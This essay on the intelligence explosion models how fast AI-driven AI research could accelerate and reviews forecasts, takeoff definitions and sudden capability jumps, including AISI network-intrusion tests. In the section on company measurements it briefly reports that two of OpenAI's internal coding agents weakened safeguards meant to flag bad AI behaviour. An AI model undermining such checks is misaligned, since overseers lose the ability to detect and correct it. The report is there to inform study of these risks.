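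Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would have made his conclusion almost empty. But he admitted that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the circumstances to use it is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. This matters because if a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be true and we could still learn little from it about a world short of chips.

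### Why the steps might come quickly

The argument so far does not establish how long each generation would take. Vinge expected progress to be fast because machines could simulate outcomes much faster than people do, just as people already outpace natural selection. He thought that progress driven by greater-than-human minds would include creating even more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale".

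Superhuman intelligence would speed up progress most where a mind can model the thing it is thinking about. A mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone, while someone testing a drug has to wait to see how patients respond. AI research falls somewhere between the two. An AI system can write and check code at machine speed, but researchers can't yet predict exactly what a large training run will produce without carrying it out.

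Chalmers described a purer version, which he called the speed explosion and traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose chip designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. Once the designers are programs, each doubling makes them work twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so the entire infinite series takes four years. Chalmers granted that physical limits would eventually stop the process, but doubted that human brains were anywhere near those limits.

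He also pointed out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. A speed explosion alone would produce only what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

### The loop as a formula

Yudkowsky described the problem as one of "cognitive reinvestment", by analogy with a business that puts its profits back into growth. What matters is how much further improvement each improvement pays for. A standard model of research makes this exact:

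growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the capability of AI software and *R* is the research effort to improve it. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. It is probably lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41 per cent. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the pace by 29 per cent unless effort rises to make up for it.

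While people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them a company can hire. If AI does all of it, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as capable supplies twice as much research. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ−β)

up to a constant that sets the units of time. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

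Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and λ − β is 0.25. Each later doubling then takes 0.841 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 10 months and the third about eight and a half. However many doublings follow, the total time stays below 12 / (1 − 0.841), or about 75 months. The first thousandfold increase takes 62 months, the second takes 11, and the third takes two.

If λ − β is −0.25, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so there is no runaway. A thousandfold increase takes about 25 years, and the next thousandfold increase would take about 139. *A* still grows more than twentyfold in the first 75 months, which would be remarkable by ordinary standards. The two cases are also hard to tell apart at first, since the second doubling ends after 22 months in the runaway case and after 26 months in this one.

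Solomonoff's speed explosion is the special case in which λ is 1, so no extra effort is wasted, and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last.

The formula represents every kind of ability as one number and holds λ and β constant, though easy ideas might run out or a new approach might supply more. It has no ceiling, so the infinite value at 75 months only marks the point where the model must fail. It also assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that nobody intervenes, and that nobody runs short of data or chips.

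### Do ideas get harder too fast?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim for which Chalmers and others have not supplied the evidence. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He relies on the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

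By this formula, runaway progress is possible even though people needed 18 times the effort to keep chip density doubling every two years. Over 40 years, density doubled about 20 times, an increase of about a millionfold. Since the pace stayed roughly constant, the extra effort must have just cancelled the extra difficulty, so 18^λ equals (2^20)^β. As 18 is about 2^4.2, λ is nearly five times β. If effort had also risen a millionfold, as it would in a closed loop, the pace would have increased enormously.

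So ideas can get much harder to find without preventing a runaway, as long as the additional research makes up for the growing difficulty. The ratio could be less favourable for AI software than for chip density.

Thorstad's argument from what he calls sublinear growth is harder to answer. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance in chess, weather forecasting and several other fields has improved roughly linearly. If each doubling of the inputs produces only a fixed improvement in intelligence, even explosive growth in the inputs need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

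Progress can look like a straight line partly because of the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are built so that every 400 points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. The effect of doubling *A* on research matters more. If it lets a company run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality on the same chips, *R* doubles and the loop works as described. If it makes a fixed number of researchers slightly cleverer, *R* may grow only with the logarithm of *A*, and then any β above zero eventually prevents runaway progress. Efficiency gains in software often have the first effect. λ determines whether a hundred thousand copies of a good researcher are worth much more than ten thousand, and nobody has tested this yet.

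### Chips and experiments

Research takes both thinking and experiments, and experiments need computing power. A simple way to include this is to write research effort *R* as *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*), where *L* is the amount of thinking, *C* is the computing power for experiments, and *a* is the weight of thinking. If AI supplies the thinking but the stock of chips stays fixed, *R* grows only as *A*^*a*, and the exponent that determines whether progress runs away falls from λ − β to *a*λ − β.

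A survey of OpenAI's researchers gives a rough estimate of *a*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median respondent would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep its AI coding agents. If those two losses would hurt about equally, then 0.7^(1−*a*) equals 0.6^*a*, and *a* is about 0.4. The question was hypothetical, so the figure is only an illustration. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 0.25 when thinking is all that matters, but −0.2 when *a* is 0.4. Each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and the runaway disappears. For a runaway to occur with *a* at 0.4, λ would have to be more than two and a half times β. The ratio from chipmaking would be high enough, though a ratio of two would not.

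Even this formula may overstate the case for runaway progress, because it lets extra thinking replace experiments without limit. If research requires a certain number of large training runs, a million brilliant AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from leading AI companies. In one version of their analysis, thinking could replace computing power quite easily, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, it hardly could at all.

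The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed for a training run, the same chips can do twice as many runs, so the useful part of *C* grows along with *A*. However, researchers tend to want experiments at the scale of the latest models, which keep getting bigger. Companies also keep buying chips, which eases the limit but makes the loop depend on how quickly chip factories and power stations can expand.

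### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing code for running models and serving them to users. This weakness matters for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because better serving code lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

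OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. As people learn which tasks agents do well, they will delegate more of them, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The figures also cover only delegated tasks. Finishing a project is much harder than finishing a single task. If a project needed five tasks in a row and each succeeded 46 per cent of the time independently, an unaided agent would complete it about once in 50 attempts. Retries would improve those odds wherever an agent can tell that it has failed.

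Usage has grown even faster than success. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured usage by what OpenAI would charge outside customers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents run for an average total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. But these figures measure inputs, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.

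The interviews in OpenAI's study give more evidence on whether people still set the pace of progress. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI itself said humans were still central to AI development.

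Anthropic used a different measure, which The Rundown AI also describes. Its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, which is a reason for caution.

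These companies counted work, whereas METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether that work had sped up progress, which is closer to what the formula describes. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR's researchers saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

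The estimate is fragile. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, and it may not apply to research without clear right answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Together, the figures show that AI is speeding up the development of AI, but people still choose the problems, start the training runs and rescue about half of even the short tasks they delegate. Checking may be the last part of the work that they can give up. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, EconoTimes reports. Agents that do such things need human supervision, which keeps part of the research at human speed. Good's condition about docility therefore affects how fast the intelligence explosion can go, as well as how safe it is.

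We can't estimate λ and β from these numbers either. METR measured one change of pace, at a company where people and machines both contributed and the supply of chips was growing. To tell whether λ exceeds β, you would want to observe several consecutive doublings with AI doing nearly all the work.

### The odds people give

In November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed the question with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They had seen much the same evidence but gave different forecasts. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert at around 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely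 than not that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2027.

Erdil attributed most of the difference to what he called a software-only singularity, in which better AI makes ever better use of a fixed pool of chips and the feedback continues "for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out". He thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20 per cent chance over three years. He gave ten years of progress in six months as an example of its speed.

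In that scenario, if ten years of progress means ten doublings and λ − β is 0.25, the first doubling can take no more than about five weeks. Feedback alone is not enough for this, so automation would also have to make research about ten times as fast from the start.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, treated this initial jump as a separate quantity in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They guessed that full automation would at first speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a middle value of 8. They also estimated how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is λ divided by β in the formula above. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1. Their estimates ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, which is only just high enough for runaway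 progress. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about 20 per cent likely that more than ten would.

Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected automated research to compress so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. His main evidence was how quickly AI had advanced in areas where a computer can check the answer. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a reply to readers later that month, he did not take back his long-standing complaint that models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job.

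Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like a job. An algorithm that lowers the cost of training is easy to score, but a decision to spend six months on one line of research rather than another is much harder to score, and OpenAI's researchers found the agents weakest at such decisions.

### From the threshold to the runaway

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual picture from Vinge's fiction, in which AI becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously" once it reaches a certain level. The formula allows this, but only for some values. Suppose that AI crosses the threshold when it takes over all AI research, and that the first doubling after that takes 12 months:

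| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until doublings take a month | Time until they pile up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 times as long | 22 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 38 months | 41 months |
| 0.25 | 0.84 times | 69 months | 75 months |
| 0.1 | 0.93 times | nearly 14 years | 15 years |
| 0.05 | 0.97 times | 27 years | 29 years |
| 0 | the same | never | never |
| −0.25 | 1.19 times | never | never |

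Strictly speaking, runaway progress begins at the threshold in every row where λ exceeds β, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. But with a difference of 0.05, the second doubling would be less than two weeks shorter than the first, and people could live alongside superhuman AI researchers for decades before progress became extraordinarily fast. With a difference of 1, progress would become that fast almost as soon as superhuman researchers arrived.

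The ratio of λ to β determines whether there is a runaway, but how long it takes depends on the difference between them. Forethought's middle ratio of 1.2 is consistent with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which differ by 0.1 and give a wait of 15 years. It is equally consistent with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, which differ by only 0.05 and give a wait of 29 years.

All these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If automation made research eight times as fast at first, as Davidson and Houlden guessed, the first doubling would take six weeks, and the 15 years would become about 22 months.

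## How fast the transition would be, and how much warning it would give

The feedback formula allows a runaway to take weeks or decades. At the USENIX conference, Vinge (2005) described a hard takeoff as a transition that takes a few days or even a few hours, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years. By September of that year, he had estimated that a hard takeoff would take "perhaps less than 100 hours" and have no obvious precursors. He thought people might not even agree on when a soft takeoff began and ended.

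A hard takeoff would be over in 100 hours, about as long as OpenAI's team took to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Vinge's soft takeoff would usually count as moderate under Bostrom's definitions.

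Vinge much preferred a soft takeoff, because it might leave time to plan and to get on good terms with the new minds. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. He said it could make a good story and suggested three: a side effect of some innocent experiment, a marketing coup that perhaps nobody intended, and the chaotic climax of an arms race.

### Why he took a hard takeoff seriously

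In 1993 Vinge wrote that the event that set off the runaway would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined one of them protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. His 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* essay, "Signs of the Singularity", has a similar scene, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. A group tries out different settings of its general theory, one experiment "finally gets things right", and the world changes within hours. These researchers are trying to build a mind, but they are surprised by which attempt works.

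He gave two reasons for thinking this possible. One was the speed of malicious code such as the Slammer worm, which in January 2003 infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. Slammer is good evidence that software can spread around the world before anyone reacts. But the worm did not become more capable as it spread. It was only 376 bytes long and ran on ordinary servers, whereas a leading AI model is billions of times larger and needs specialised chips.

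Vinge's other reason was the rise of humans among the animals. Early humans could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals could, and machines as far beyond people might speed up change by a similar factor. Vinge estimated that people were thousands of times faster than natural selection. If machines were 1,000 times faster than people, they would make a century of change in about five weeks. At 8,800 times the human pace, it would take 100 hours. So his figure is about what the analogy suggests, as long as machines are that much faster at everything the change requires, including building things.

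Gizmodo interpreted Vinge as saying that a hard takeoff was probable, but in the passage it quotes he argues only that one is possible. In 2005 he had gone a little further, mentioning reasons for granting it "plausibility -- even likelihood".

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote for the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, thought instead that machines would become more intelligent generation by generation, under ordinary commercial and social pressures, so the singularity would be a period rather than an event.

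### Avalanches and earthquakes

Vinge compared the precursors of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. Either can have warning signs, but people can't use them to predict exactly when it will happen. An avalanche forecaster who finds a weak layer in the snow can warn that the danger on north-facing slopes is high today, but can't say which slope will slide or when. Earthquakes are harder to predict, because only about one in twenty small ones is followed by a larger one nearby within days, and seismologists can't tell in advance which one it will be.

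Vinge expected plenty of general warning before the singularity, much as people can know that a slope is dangerous without knowing when it will give way. He predicted in 1993 that the singularity would loom larger until the idea became commonplace, and that it might "still be a great surprise" when it came. The idea has become commonplace, and the heads of AI companies now discuss it on podcasts.

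In 1993 he also used the avalanche to illustrate how small causes can have huge effects. People could influence how the singularity began, though they might not know which nudge was the right one. In notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that he seemed to be watching "not a trend, but an avalanche". By then he was thinking of the breadth of the movement, with hundreds of thousands of researchers advancing along several paths at once, many of them unaware that they were part of it. He now thought the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, might be a better comparison than the rise of humans. It took millions of years, and he thought the coming era might produce as much variety in decades. A transition lasting decades would be a soft takeoff, which people could watch as it happened.

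### Warning against certainty

A hard takeoff would give people little evidence beforehand, but if its effects reached the outside world, few would doubt afterwards that it had happened, and historians could date it to the week. A soft takeoff would produce evidence for years, but every piece would have another explanation, and no single day would stand out. One would expect an argument like the one over Altman's remarks in 2026 both during a soft takeoff and if there were no takeoff at all.

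Anyone who waits for clear evidence of a takeoff before acting will get it too late if the takeoff is hard. If it is soft, they may never get it, because the signs that a takeoff is approaching are the same kind as the signs that it has begun. A government would therefore have to choose a measurable trigger in advance and act on it while reasonable people still disagreed about what it meant.

The trade-off between advance warning and a clear date is weakest for takeoffs of intermediate speed. A takeoff lasting six months would give some useful warning, and people could still say afterwards which year it happened in.

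### Moravec's smooth curve

When discussion of the singularity was just beginning, Hans Moravec replied to Vinge that someone enhanced in step with the machines would find the whole transition smooth. Vinge recalled that Moravec said this on a river boat in Pittsburgh, and thought it was just after the 1982 panel.

Moravec's argument shows that crossing the threshold to superhuman intelligence need not feel like anything. The threshold still exists if it is defined by comparison with a fixed standard, such as the best unaided human thinkers of a given year. A girl who outgrows her mother notices nothing on the day it happens, but it could be detected with a tape measure. In the same way, an enhanced person could compare their abilities with those of unenhanced people and discover that they had passed them.

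Intelligibility, however, depends on the observer. The same events could seem gradual and easy to follow to people with enhanced intelligence but incomprehensible to everyone else, and both groups would be right.

The speed of the transition limits who could have Moravec's experience. To keep up with a 100-hour takeoff, a person would need a better link to the machines every few hours and a brain able to absorb each improvement, which a living brain can hardly do. If the machine portion did nearly all of the thinking instead, it is doubtful that the person would still be the one keeping up. In 2010 Vinge reported that many enthusiasts found amplification comforting, since the singularity might then be as "transparent and navigable" as earlier technological revolutions. He agreed that it could proceed gradually, but thought abrupt amplification wouldn't be especially safe, for much the same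 reason as his friend Gannis.

### Christiano's test

Vinge's two speeds are hard to test, since he did not say what would mark the start or the finish. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a measurable definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that is complete before the first one-year doubling. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of 2.8 per cent a year. A four-year doubling needs 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. A one-year doubling needs 100 per cent.

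A four-year doubling would also provide warning, because a single year of 19 per cent growth would astonish economists. But during that year, nobody could use the definition to tell whether the takeoff was slow, because that depends on whether the four-year doubling finishes before a one-year doubling starts.

AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether the world economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases, both from periods with sparse data. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled within 4,000 years, and probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. It found no such case in the industrial revolution.

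A runaway described by the feedback formula would usually follow this pattern too, unless each doubling took less than a quarter as long as the one before. Even Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, would count as slow if world output rose in step with the machines' abilities.

Yudkowsky doubted that economic output would rise in step with AI's abilities. In comments on Christiano's essay in 2021, he said he expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, more or less at once. One of his reasons was that regulation and habit, not technology, set the pace of much of the economy. People could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would barely change when anyone got the injection. On this view, machines could become very capable while economic growth stayed ordinary,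 until one of them could get round those barriers.

Yudkowsky also argued that something almost as good as a breakthrough often achieves almost nothing. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" of humans, but they have not got 10 per cent of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this was a reason AI might be different, but not evidence that it would be.

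So far, companies have sold a great deal of AI that is still worse than people at many things, as Christiano would expect. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, even though AI has become very capable, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

Yudkowsky's other comparison was with a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in the design produces a completely different result. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, about 45 neutrons are left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 billion.

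The first nuclear reactor shows that a sharp threshold can be predicted. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942, measured the neutrons as they added each layer of graphite and uranium, and worked out in advance which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. When it did, its intensity doubled about every two minutes, slowly enough for them to shut it down by hand. Fermi could predict the threshold because he had a theory that connected it to his measurements, and nobody has such a theory for AI.

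### When smooth progress looks like a jump

Economic output can also jump without any jump in AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for a long time and still be too small to notice. Suppose it begins at 1 per cent of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. The whole economy then grows by 6, 14, 42 and 113 per cent in the first four years. The first one-year doubling begins about four months before the first four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff counts as fast by Christiano's definition. If the AI part only tripled each year, the first four-year doubling would finish about two months before the first one-year doubling began.

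In both cases the AI part grows along a regular curve, so someone who tracked it would have years of warning, compared with perhaps two years for someone who tracked only world output.

A smooth transition could still be quick. Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, with significantly superhuman systems less than a year later. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but would be dangerous to ski down.

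Tests of AI can produce jumps in a similar way. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a system that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the task 11 per cent of the time, assuming mistakes are independent. At 95 per cent reliability per step, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. The first improvement looks like a breakthrough, though the system has only gone from failing one step in five to failing one in twenty. Longer tasks exaggerate the effect. With 32 steps, the success rates are 0.1, 19 and 72 per cent.

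In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed dozens of tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, at which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero if only the exact answer counts. With partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

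All-or-nothing scoring explained many of the jumps, but the jumps can still be harmful because some real tasks also require every step to succeed. A burglar who can open only four of five locks steals nothing until he learns to open the fifth. Partial scores can show how close a system is to succeeding while it still fails, but only if testers know beforehand which ability to look for and what its steps are.

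### Two rapid rises in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that uses small, game-like environments without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported at the test's launch in March that people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the result, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

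Eight months is not much warning, and the score in March gave little hint of what was coming, because a system can score near zero whether it is close to success or decades away. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores also shows that how people connect a model to a task can matter as much as substantial improvements to the model. But people can reach the top of this scale, so a perfect score would show only how fast AI caught up with them on these puzzles, not how fast it would surpass them.

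The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a small and weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model 16. No model had completed the attack before April, so until then the models' progress was visible only in the number of steps they completed.

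A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier rate, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the 32 steps were independent, that doubling would require reliability per step to rise only from about 96.3 to 98.4 per cent.

AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had captured the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that there were 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and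 cost $168. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So AISI has not shown that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real, well-defended company. The April and December tests also used different networks, so their results don't form a single trend.

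The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another company, Irregular, compares the same two models on other attacks and reports a steadier improvement. Success rates rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on medium ones and from 17 to 39 on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. How sudden the improvement looks therefore depends on the test.

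AISI's surprise is more worrying because it had also been following a smooth measure. It tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had revised the figure to 4.7 months by February. AISI later found that new models had exceeded its earlier trends too. Over the eight months from April to December, the older estimate implies a doubling and the newer one an increase of more than three times. AISI also found that the limit testers put on a model's computing power affects how fast progress appears to be. So even with a good curve, the specialists could see which way things were going but couldn't predict how long their next test would last.

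Test results also take time to reach anyone else. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. That delay would hardly matter in a soft takeoff, but a hard takeoff could be over in the time AISI spent testing.

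## Signs that the threshold is near, and how they have turned out

A sign is evidence that the threshold is near only if you are more likely to see it when the threshold is near than when it isn't. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance that the threshold is less than five years away, which is odds of 1 to 9. If they then see a sign that is three times as likely when the threshold is near as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. Two more signs of the same strength raise the odds to 27 to 9, or 75 per cent, as long as the three are independent.

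The signs are rarely independent in AI. A boom in spending on chips raises test scores, sales and the number of news stories about the singularity together, so anyone who has seen the scores rise should already partly expect the other two. Suppose that, once the earlier signs are known, the second sign is only 1.5 times as likely if the threshold is near as if it is not, and the third only 1.2 times. The odds that the threshold is near then reach 5.4 to 9, a probability of about 37 per cent.

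The absence of a sign is also evidence, but its strength varies. Suppose a sign appears 90 per cent of the time when the threshold is near and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. Seeing it triples the odds that the threshold is near, and not seeing it divides them by seven, which lowers a 10 per cent probability to less than 2 per cent. A sign that appears 30 per cent of the time when the threshold is near and 10 per cent of the time otherwise also triples the odds, but its absence lowers a 10 per cent probability only to about 8 per cent.

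In his 2005 USENIX talk, Vinge told his audience to distrust any single projection, however sophisticated, and to work out several scenarios and look for symptoms of each. He had listed symptoms of an approaching singularity in 1993, and he described symptoms of failure that year and in two later talks. He attached no numbers to them, so scoring them takes some judgment.

### Jobs, ideas and novels

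In 1993 Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs. He thought truly productive work would belong to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and that the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true.

The automation has arrived. OpenAI's agents, for example, finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's staff give them. There is much less evidence of the unemployment. *No Widespread Displacement*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford (2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of the exposed jobs disappeared. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's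 *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

Employment has fallen more clearly in call centres, though these are hardly elite jobs. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. But The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that, according to the Philippine industry association, its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

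Employers who expect AI to do more of the work would probably stop hiring before they dismissed anyone, so early displacement would look like falling youth hiring with a steady headcount. An ordinary slowdown produces the same pattern, because young people are always the easiest not to hire. The Canadian result suggests that at least some of the fall has nothing to do with AI. This is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is near, and a ratio above 2 would be hard to defend.

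The absence of mass unemployment is also weak evidence that the threshold is far off. If a system can do 95 per cent of a job, someone still has to do the rest, and a firm may take years to reorganise around the system. Unemployment could therefore stay low until shortly before the threshold, or even for some time after it.

Vinge also predicted that ideas would spread ever faster and that even the most radical would soon become commonplace. A month after his talk, the physics laboratory CERN put the World Wide Web's software in the public domain. After that, his prediction was going to come true whether or not anyone built a superhuman mind, so its success is almost no evidence that anyone is about to build one.

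His third symptom was that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he expected people in other creative fields to run into it as well. He had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. By 2005, Vinge reckoned that about half of modern interstellar adventure stories had post-human or transhuman characters somewhere in the background. The symptom was therefore well developed more than twenty years ago, so its presence now doesn't show that the threshold is any nearer than it was then. Vinge himself could still imagine a future two decades away, since *Rainbows End*, the novel he was finishing at the time, is set in 2025.

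### Symptoms of failure

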